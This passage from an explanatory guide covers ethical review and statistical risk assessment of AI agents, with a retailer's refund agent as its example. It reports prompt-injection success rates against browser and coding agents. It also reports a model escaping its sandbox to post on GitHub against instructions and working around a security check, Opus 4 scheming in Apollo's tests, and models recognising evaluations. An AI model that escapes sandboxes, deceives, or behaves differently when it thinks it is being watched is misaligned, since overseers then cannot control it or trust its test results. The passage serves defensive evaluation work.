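Organisations can draw on existing requirements, standards and templates for this review. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a fundamental rights impact assessment. OMB memo M-25-21 gives US agencies minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. IEEE 7000 is a 2021 engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The UK Ministry of Defence requires ethical risk assessments,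 and its training card for project teams, *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, explains when to do them. Microsoft published its internal impact assessment template in 2022.

| Instrument | Who completes it | What they have to produce | When they return to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | For high-risk AI: public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance | The period and frequency of use, the groups affected, the risks to them, human oversight and complaint arrangements | When the information goes out of date |
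| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Tests, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer's comments, a signature accepting the risk, and a route of appeal | Periodically and after significant modifications |
| IEEE 7000 | Any organisation that adopts it | A ranked list of stakeholders' values, and design requirements traced to those values | Throughout design |
| UK Ministry of Defence assessment | Defence project teams | An assessment of ethical risks against the Ministry's AI principles | At the start, after material changes and in continuing reviews |
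| Microsoft impact assessment | Microsoft's product teams | Intended uses, stakeholders, benefits, harms, known limits, and the effects of failure and misuse | Yearly, for new uses and before each new release stage |

The EU assessment would not apply to the refund agent, because the retailer provides no public service and makes no credit or insurance decisions. Organisations that complete the assessment must send the results to a regulator, but Article 27 doesn't list test results among the assessment's contents. An organisation could therefore describe its risks well without showing how often the system fails.

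IEEE 7000 is most useful before there is anything to test. A team using it might record that customers value equal treatment, and derive a requirement that the agent accept claims in five languages. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for release. Microsoft's template is closer to the eight questions, and it suits staged release because the team has to return to the assessment before each new group gets access. The Ministry of Defence counts a move from a non-operational to an operational setting as a material change. The equivalent for the retailer would be moving the agent from drafting refunds to issuing them.

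The OMB memo M-25-21 comes closest to requiring the evidence an ethical review needs. Agencies must test a system before deployment, even if they can only send it queries and observe the outputs, and compare its expected benefit with that of the existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who was not involved in development looks for gaps, and their comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy, which may help explain why so much of the content survived a change of administration.

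The memo has two gaps that matter for agents. First, it exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but an agent in a pilot can still move real people's money. Second, the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact. The government was still applying the memo in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, generally fall outside the high-impact category. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides the justification for the decision.

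Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can summarise candidates, recommend some of them and strongly influence who gets the job without counting as high-impact. The objection is convincing when officials review the tool's output hurriedly. An employee who approves a refund draft in one minute has done little independent review, so someone would have to check how long officials spend on each applicant before relying on the exemption.

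Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet the minimum practices or stop the non-compliant uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security and Justice had not published updated inventories. The rule had some effect, but a single threshold also gives agencies a reason to argue that their uses fall below it. Canada reduces that incentive by using four impact levels and requiring more senior approval at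 the higher ones.

### Whether ethical review changes anything

Stanford's panel, the Ethics and Society Review, had more power than most reviewers because researchers could not receive a grant from the university's AI institute until they completed its review. Applicants described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explained how their project's design would reduce those risks. At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. It could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

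In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones for a response, and eventually supported every proposal. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, in which 58% said the review had influenced their design and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could be well under half.

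Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people applied to the programme because it included the review. "Influenced" can also cover a modest change. The panel worried that oppressive employers or governments might use one project's technology for sensing stress at work. The researchers satisfied the panel by promising to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in all their papers, but this would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

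*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers did after an ethical objection. The study identified papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, that a reviewer had flagged for ethics and that were rejected or withdrawn. It compared 446 of these papers with later public versions. In 217 cases the researchers had changed nothing relevant to the objection, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In the other 76 (17%), they had changed methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or adding safety evaluations.

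The 17% could understate the review's influence, because the sample excludes projects that researchers abandoned after a flag. It could also overstate it, because some authors may have made the changes for other reasons. The figure isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, which comes from researchers' own reports. Stanford's panel also intervened before researchers received funding, while conference reviewers usually see a project after the experiments are finished, and that difference probably matters. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found partial concessions that authors made during the review but left out of later versions, when the original reviewers no longer had any say.

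They recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when resubmitting a paper. The retailer should do the same with its agent. If the team withdraws the agent after an objection and proposes it again six months later under another name, the file should still include the objection and the team's response.

Company ethics staff often lack Stanford's control over funding and can't review projects as early. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, could not easily express their concerns in the metrics the companies rewarded, and lost useful contacts whenever management reorganised teams. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

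Widder, Zhen and colleagues found a similar lack of power among software engineers in *It's about power* (2023), which draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. Company incentives or their own insecure position often kept even well-placed engineers from resolving the concerns they identified. People with a grievance may be more willing to take part in such studies, so the studies cannot show how many companies work this way. But where this obstacle exists, better questions would not remove it, since these workers had already spotted the problem. The retailer could give its reviewers leverage similar to Stanford's by keeping the refund tool disconnected until they have finished.

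Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has done any of this. Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's public account of a system's tests and risks) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and of those, only these four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

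The Index covers public information up to the end of 2025, and some developers may have run tests that they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Disclosure was worst for business platforms, which a retailer would be most likely to buy from. For these platforms, 66% of the entries on safety and evaluation were blank. A retailer that buys its agent should ask for the evidence file before signing, and record as untested anything the vendor will not show.

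## Recalculating risk from test results

The likelihoods in the refund agent's risk register are still the team's guesses from before testing. Once the evidence file is complete, the team replaces them with measurements, working through seven steps for each line of the register:

1. Read the failures and correct the count.
2. Replace the guessed likelihood with the measured rate and an interval around it.
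3. Multiply by expected use to get the number of harms per day or per year.
4. Revise the severity in the light of what happened in the failures.
5. Add a line for any harm that first appeared in testing.
6. Repair the faults, retest and recalculate.
7. State what remains unknown.

### Wrong refunds

The testers run 2,000 conversations through the agent, in the same mix as the retailer's real traffic, and it pays six refunds it should have refused. Someone has to read the six transcripts before anyone uses that number. El Filali and Bedar point out that an apparent failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test setup. The settings used in a test can also differ from those recorded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an outside tester, the security firm Gray Swan, had labelled some earlier runs as "without thinking" when a default setting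 had left the model's extended reasoning on.

The program that grades the conversations makes mistakes too. If it marks only 0.5% of correct conversations as failures, 2,000 tests will produce about ten false failures, more than the six real ones. Failures the grader misses are harder to find, so staff should also read a random sample of the conversations that passed. Suppose they do this and the count is still six.

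Six failures in 2,000 conversations is a rate of 0.3%, but another 2,000 might have produced three failures or ten. The 95% interval, which accounts for this chance variation, runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%. Six or more failures would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring at the lower rate, as would six or fewer at the upper rate. At 10,000 conversations a day, the interval corresponds to 11 to 65 wrong refunds, with a best estimate of 30. At an average of $60 each, they would cost the retailer between $660 and $3,900 a day.

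Over a year, the best estimate is $657,000 and the upper end is about $1.4 million. If the head of payments finds that range too wide to plan with, more testing would narrow it. For example, with 24 failures in 8,000 conversations, the rate would still be 0.3%, but the interval would shrink to 0.19% to 0.45%.

The multiplication only works if the tests and the expected use are counted in the same unit. About 2,000 of the retailer's daily conversations include a refund claim. If the 0.3% had come from tests on refund claims instead of ordinary conversations, the team would have to multiply it by the 2,000 daily claims, which gives six wrong refunds a day. Multiplying by all 10,000 daily conversations would overstate the harm fivefold.

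Testing can also show that the severity in the register is wrong. Huo and colleagues mention tool timeouts among the partial failures that an agent's tests should cover, so the testers make the payment system respond slowly in 50 conversations. In three of them, the agent assumes that its first payment has failed and pays again. The $200 ceiling applies to each payment, so a customer who is owed $150 could receive $300. The register incorrectly lists $200 as the maximum cost of a wrong refund.

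The team adds a line for double payment and changes the payment software to reject a second refund for the same item. Cuneo and colleagues recommend this kind of fix for serious prohibitions because it works however the agent interprets its instructions. The team repeats the 50 tests and finds no double payment. That result would be weak evidence alone, but engineers can also read the rule in the code and test it directly.

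### Prompt injection and the rule of three

For the second line of the register, a tester sends the agent 300 messages with hidden instructions to disclose customer data. Twenty-four succeed, a rate of 8% with an interval of about 5% to 12%. The security team expects 20 such attacks a day, so at 8% the agent would disclose data about 584 times a year. In some of the 24 transcripts, the agent gave out a home address. The register listed only order details as data that might leak, so the severity goes up regardless of the likelihood.

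After the engineers repair the agent, the tester tries 300 new attacks, and all of them fail. The success rate could still be above zero. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 failed attacks, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

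At 20 attacks a day, a 1% rate means 73 disclosures a year. From the test alone, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 73. To show fewer than one disclosure a year, the team would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 7,300, which takes 3 × 7,300 = 21,900 attempts without a disclosure. One successful attack among them would raise the upper limit from one disclosure a year to about 1.6.

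A 1% success rate per attempt can still create a high risk because attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, and the retailer would receive 100 attempts in five days.

That formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, which is often untrue. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. With an independent 4.7% chance each time, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rates were lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so further attempts in the resistant ones add little. A team with results like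 these should find out where its agent is vulnerable, because a real attacker will concentrate on those situations.

The setting matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

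A clean test is also weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. If the tester's 300 attempts were 30 attacks repeated ten times each, and every repeat gave the same result, the team would have only 30 independent results. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 10% instead of 1%.

The attacks in a retest have to be new, because the engineers designed the repair by studying the 24 that worked. The team should also decide the size of the retest beforehand and keep every result. If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, a test of 100 attempts will still show no successful attacks 37% of the time. A team that tries three useless repairs and runs 100 attempts after each has about a 75% chance of getting at least one such result, and it will be tempted to put only that result in the file.

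### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Few teams can run 21,900 attacks to assess one entry in a risk register. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate rare failures from a much smaller test. Their method builds on the fact that a pass or fail result discards information. An attack that fails in one run may still succeed once in every thousand, and the team can measure that rate by running the attack many times.

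Jones and colleagues call the chance that an input produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most inputs, so much of the danger comes from the few inputs where it is highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one input in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that, when *n* is large, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

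Suppose that one attack in 100 on the refund agent has more than a 0.01% chance of succeeding, and one in 1,000 has more than a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 3.89 for one attack in 100,000, or a probability of 2%. The team would expect the worst of 100,000 attacks to work about once in 50 tries, even though it has tested only 1,000 attacks and perhaps seen none succeed on the first try. Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest values in the test instead of using two points.

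The researchers tested this on several of Anthropic's models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results rather than only the highest. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

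The method also worked without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make the model choose a harmful answer, such as one that increased its own power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks a harmful answer may not take the corresponding action with real tools.

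They also found that an agent with heavy traffic can have a high chance of at least one failure even if no single input is dangerous. If each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily conversations had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious error, the retailer would have a 39% chance of at least one such error each day, and nobody would find a conversation that reliably reproduced it.

A tenfold error is still large for a release decision, because a forecast of 73 disclosures a year could mean that the actual number is seven or 730. Jones and colleagues also assume that later inputs resemble the tested ones, whereas attackers change their methods when they fail. The retailer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which lines of the register need more testing or tighter limits, but a low forecast can't replace the clean attempts that the rule of three requires.

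### The published record of a browser agent

Anthropic's retesting of its browser agent is unusually well documented. At several stages of the release, the company published attack success rates from before and after it added safeguards. The agent, now called Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, clicks, and fills in forms using the customer's logins, so a successful prompt injection could give an attacker access to the customer's accounts.

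Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, reports tests of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's email without asking. Anthropic gave the agent to 1,000 customers, blocked it from financial and some other sites, and had it ask before risky actions such as purchases. The tests used an experimental mode in which the agent asked for permission less often.

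The programmer Simon Willison (2025) responded that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate" and that he could not imagine how releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. His judgement is hard to dispute for the autonomous mode, since an attacker who can reach a thousand inboxes would succeed in more than a hundred. But the rate applies only when somebody attacks, and Anthropic did not estimate how often customers would meet an attack. Without that estimate, nobody could complete the third step of the reassessment or say how many customers would suffer harm.

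In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The company extended access to everyone on its Max plan but warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

By 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's original test succeeded against newer models, so the company retired the test and had professional red-teamers write stronger attacks. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases without additional safeguards and in none with them. Anthropic then released the agent on every paid plan and let it act without asking for approval each time, because a classifier now checked whether each action was safe. In September the company repeated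 the testing with Fable 5.1, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

| Date | Model and test | Without additional safeguards | With safeguards | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version, 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% | 1,000 customers |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, adaptive attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% | Max plan |
| 2026 | Opus 5, professional attacks | 3.8% | 0% | All paid plans |
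| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1,100 attempts | 2.6% | 0% | All paid plans |

The rows do not form a single trend, because the attacks changed as well as the agent. Anthropic later ran the stronger attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, and they succeeded 16.7% of the time. In the November test, attacks on the same combination had succeeded 1.4% of the time. The model reasoned at greater length in the later test, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the twelvefold difference probably comes from better attacks. A confidence interval around the 1.4% would not have accounted for this, since it covers only random variation among attacks of the same kind.

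The true rate for Fable 5.1 could also be higher than the observed zero. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.3%. If the ten attempts in each environment always came out alike, there would be only 110 independent results, and the upper limit would be 2.7%. The appropriate limit is presumably somewhere between the two.

### Safeguards that fail together

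Measuring each safeguard alone and multiplying the miss rates avoids a large test, but the result is correct only if the safeguards miss attacks for unrelated reasons. If the retailer's filter on incoming messages misses 10% of attacks and its checker on outgoing replies also misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% only under that condition.

Suppose that five attacks in every 100 use a language that neither safeguard handles well. Both miss those five, and each also misses five of the other 95. Even if their mistakes on the 95 are independent, the pair lets through about 5.3 attacks in 100, over five times the figure obtained by multiplying their miss rates. At 20 attacks a day, that is about one disclosure a day instead of one every five days. Safeguards can easily share a weakness like this, for example if the filter and the checker run on the same language model, or if the same engineer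 wrote both from the same list of attacks.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and its other models show that a safeguard's success rate can transfer poorly from one model to another. The company tested several models as coding agents against a strong automated attacker, with and without probes that screen what the agent reads for hidden instructions. For Opus 5, the probes cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 18.2%, stopping about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Applying that 80% to Sonnet 5, where 19.5% of attacks succeeded without probes, would predict a rate of 3.9%, but the measured rate was 15.8%. The probes stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5, perhaps because the attacks that got past the model were also the hardest for the probes to detect.

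One safeguard can weaken another. When a separate classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in 11% of attempts in the browser test without additional safeguards, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of them succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the request. Testing the newer model alone would have missed most of the problem. Anthropic found the same pattern in coding and says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

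The team should therefore measure the complete agent with every safeguard on, then switch off one safeguard at a time to see how much each contributes. Cuneo and colleagues advise recording a linked chain of failures in the risk register as one scenario. For example, if a hidden instruction gets past the filter and makes the agent misuse the order records and leak an address, the retailer has one risk with one likelihood. If the team entered it as three independent events, someone might multiply the three small probabilities and underestimate the risk. A second safeguard helps most when it works differently from the first, as hiding home addresses from the agent would.

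### Wrong refusals and the average

For the third line of the register, the testers submit 600 valid refund claims to the repaired agent. The retailer has set a limit of 6% for wrong refusals. The agent refuses 34 of the 600, or 5.7%, and passes.

| Customers | Valid claims tested | Wrongly refused | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 400 | 16 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.4% |
| Limited English | 200 | 18 | 9% | 5.4% to 13.9% |
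| All | 600 | 34 | 5.7% | |

The agent refuses valid claims from customers with limited English at more than twice the rate for other customers, and well above the limit. This would be even harder to see in the average for real traffic, because the testers deliberately included many customers from the smaller group. If the retailer received 1,800 valid claims a day, 180 of them from customers with limited English, the agent would refuse about 65 claims from fluent customers and 16 from the others, for an overall rate of 4.5%.

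The right way to check whether the difference could be chance is to calculate an interval around the difference itself. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the two groups' separate intervals overlap slightly. If the agent had instead refused 12 of the 200 customers with limited English, the gap would have been 2 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 5.8. The team would then have needed more tests to tell whether the agent treated the groups differently.

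The retailer should apply the 6% limit to each group, which sends the agent back for repair. The second group's true rate might be under 6%, since its interval begins at 5.4%, but the team is asking for permission, and a result that doesn't prove the limit was broken should not count as meeting it. The transcripts may show what to repair. If many of the 18 customers sent a photograph that the agent couldn't read, sending every claim with a photograph to staff would be a simple remedy, and the team could retest it on new claims from both groups.

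### Residual risk in medical devices, and scores made from ranks

Medical device manufacturers have followed a similar procedure for years. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these devices' risks, requires a manufacturer to check that each safeguard is in place and that it works. The manufacturer then evaluates the residual risk against criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it looks for further safeguards, and it may argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk only if no further safeguard is practicable. It must also check whether the safeguards have introduced new hazards or made existing ones worse. Finally, it evaluates the residual risk of the whole device, since many individually tolerable risks may not be tolerable together.

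An agent's reviewers could adopt almost all of this. AI teams seem most likely to omit the check for harm caused by safeguards, which would have caught the fallback to an older model in Anthropic's browser test. When nobody can estimate a probability, a manufacturer following the standard lists the possible consequences and bases its decision on those instead of inventing a number. The retailer could do the same if it had no idea how often people would attack the refund agent. The main difference is that a device's design usually stays fixed after approval, while the refund agent's model may change.

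ISO 14971 does not prescribe a formula for combining likelihood and severity. Many organisations rank each from 1 to 5 and multiply the ranks, which works badly. Ranks only put things in order, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as likely or severe as a 2, and multiplying them can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger.

Suppose the retailer gives a likelihood of 5 to anything that happens more than once a day, and 2 to anything that happens between once a year and once a month. A loss below $100 has a severity of 1, and one between $1,000 and $10,000 has a severity of 3. Wrong refunds, at 30 a day and $60 each, cost $657,000 a year and score 5 × 1 = 5. A fault that costs $2,000 three times a year scores 2 × 3 = 6, so it appears more serious even though it costs only $6,000 a year.

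Ranks also hide progress and uncertainty. Fixing the prompt injection fault cut expected disclosures from 584 a year to 73 at most, but it would lower the likelihood rank only from 5 to 4, if 4 means between once a week and once a day. Wrong refunds would rank 5 whether there were 11 or 65 a day. Coloured ranks are acceptable for sorting risks early on, when the team has only guesses. Once it has measurements, the register should show rates, amounts and intervals.

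### The revised register

The register contains these estimates after the fixes for prompt injection and double payment, but before any change to how the agent refuses claims.

| Harm | Test result | Expected use | Expected harm | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 6 of 2,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations a day | 11 to 65 a day, costing $660 to $3,900 | Whether dishonest customers will learn which false claims work |
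| Double payment | 0 of 50 slow payments after the repair | Number of slow payments not yet counted | None if the payment rule holds | Whether a refund can reach the bank by a route that avoids the rule |
| Disclosure of customer data | 0 of 300 new attacks after the repair | 20 attacks a day, a guess | 0 to 73 a year | The real number of attacks, and how attackers will adapt |
| Wrong refusals, fluent customers | 16 of 400 valid claims | 1,620 valid claims a day | 37 to 104 a day | How many of these customers will appeal |
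| Wrong refusals, limited English | 18 of 200 valid claims | 180 valid claims a day | 10 to 25 a day | Which languages and kinds of claim cause the errors |

The last column needs as much care as the others because the intervals account only for chance in the tests, not for errors in the expected use. If the retailer received 40 attacks a day instead of 20, the upper limit for disclosures would double to 146 a year, even though the agent had not changed. The intervals also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which needs separate evidence.

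The risk register should list an owner for each unknown and a way to reduce it. Before any customer uses the agent, the security team can count suspicious messages in the existing customer service inbox for a month to replace its guess of 20 attacks a day. Nobody can measure how attackers will adapt to an agent they have not yet seen, so that unknown must still be listed when the register goes to the person who decides on the release.

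## How far test results predict behaviour after release

The intervals in the revised register hold only if the retailer releases the agent it tested, customers use it much as the testers did, and it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. The testers may also have missed things the agent can do. Correcting for these gaps is cruder than calculating an interval, because it depends on judging how far the tests differed from real use, but a reviewer who leaves the interval unchanged assumes there was no difference.

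### Changes after the tests

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company against releasing it, even to its own staff. When Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, the model schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card when it released a later version that May. Anthropic explained that early versions had followed harmful instructions too readily, and that further training had largely corrected this.

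Apollo's advice concerned a version that customers never received, while the assurance about the released version came from Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic later argued that the risk of sabotage by the released Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible. In such cases, a reviewer should ask the assessor who objected to repeat the tests on the corrected version. Apollo's tests showed what the early model might do when told to pursue a goal at all costs. Few customers give an agent that instruction, so the tests gave little indication of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

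Most changes are much smaller. Suppose that after the 2,000 test conversations, the retailer's team adds a sentence to the refund agent's instructions asking it to pay regular customers more quickly. The team reruns 500 of the conversations on the new version and finds two wrong refunds. The rate is 0.4%, with an interval from 0.05% to 1.44%, so the register should now show 5 to 144 wrong refunds a day instead of 11 to 65. Combining the two sets of tests would narrow the range, but only by assuming that the new sentence had no effect, which the team reran the conversations to check.

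The reviewer needs to know what has changed since the last full test, including any changes by the model's supplier. If nobody has rerun any tests on the new version, the rate measured on the old version is only a guess at the new version's rate.

### Short tests and long tasks

The long-running model whose staff trial OpenAI paused in 2026 shows how much behaviour a test setting can fail to reveal. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, while the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After an hour the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed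 the post, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries.

If OpenAI had stopped that run after thirty minutes, it would have seen no failure. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. In another case, a security check blocked the model's first attempt to reach other systems' private answers. The model then worked around the check and said openly that it was doing so. Tests designed for shorter tasks had given little warning of these problems.

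Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always attempt the same thing in the replay. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. This is encouraging, but it covers only limited use by OpenAI's own staff.

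The retailer can roughly correct for conversation length. If the test conversations averaged ten steps, a wrong-refund rate of 0.3% is about 0.03% per step. If 500 of the 10,000 daily conversations run to fifty steps because the customer keeps arguing, each of these has a 1.5% chance of ending in a wrong refund at the same rate per step, and the expected number of wrong refunds rises from 30 a day to 36. If the risk per step triples after the tenth step, as it might if the agent starts to follow its instructions less reliably, the expected number is about 48.

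Hostile users need a separate calculation, because their behaviour depends on what they learn about the agent. If 1% of the 2,000 daily claims come from people who have found a false story that works half the time, the retailer will pay ten more wrong refunds a day, and no number of tests with honest customers would reveal this.

A reviewer should therefore compare the longest test with the longest conversation the team expects, and check which tools were real and who, if anyone, played the dishonest customer. If nobody did, the register should give a range based on a stated assumption, such as the 1% above, until the retailer has evidence from a small first release.

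### Abilities the testers did not find

A measured failure rate can be too high or too low, but a capability test usually underestimates what an agent can do. People outside the company have more time than the testers had, and they may think of better methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as improving the software around it.

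The framework also adds a safety margin. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. As a result, some models get stricter safeguards than they need. That seems reasonable when the threshold concerns biological weapons, but perhaps excessive when the worst outcome is a $200 refund.

Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.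 When a test is too easy to show the limit of an agent's abilities, any claim about that limit is a judgement and should be labelled as one in the evidence file.

Tests can undercount even the misconduct that happens during them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its evaluations. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and presents the monitor's figures as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. If the miss rate is known, evaluators can estimate how many cases were missed. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of cases and reports 24 has probably missed about six.

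Suppose that in the first week the outside tester found three ways to make the refund agent reveal another customer's order, and in the second week found three more. The tester was still finding new ones when the contract ended, so there are clearly more than six. A second week with no discoveries would have been more reassuring, although another tester might have had different ideas. The reviewer should ask how long the testers worked, what tools they had, and whether they were still making progress when they stopped. If they were, the retailer should assume that the agent can be made to disclose anything it can read, and rely on limiting what it can read.

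### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, the rate of misbehaviour measured in testing will be lower than the rate after release.

When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

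The 96% figure is high, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can suspect a test without changing what it does. Measuring how often the model suspects a test in real use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does, would show how much the suspicion matters. If it suspected a test just as often with real customers, its good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use.

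OpenAI has made the first of these measurements for an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the model's real conversations with several kinds of test. A separate run of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test, and automated monitors checked the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion.

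| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about how people oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It mentioned that it might be in a test far less often when it wasn't asked. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 and the 26.8% for GPT-5.2 come from different tests and methods, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable trend.

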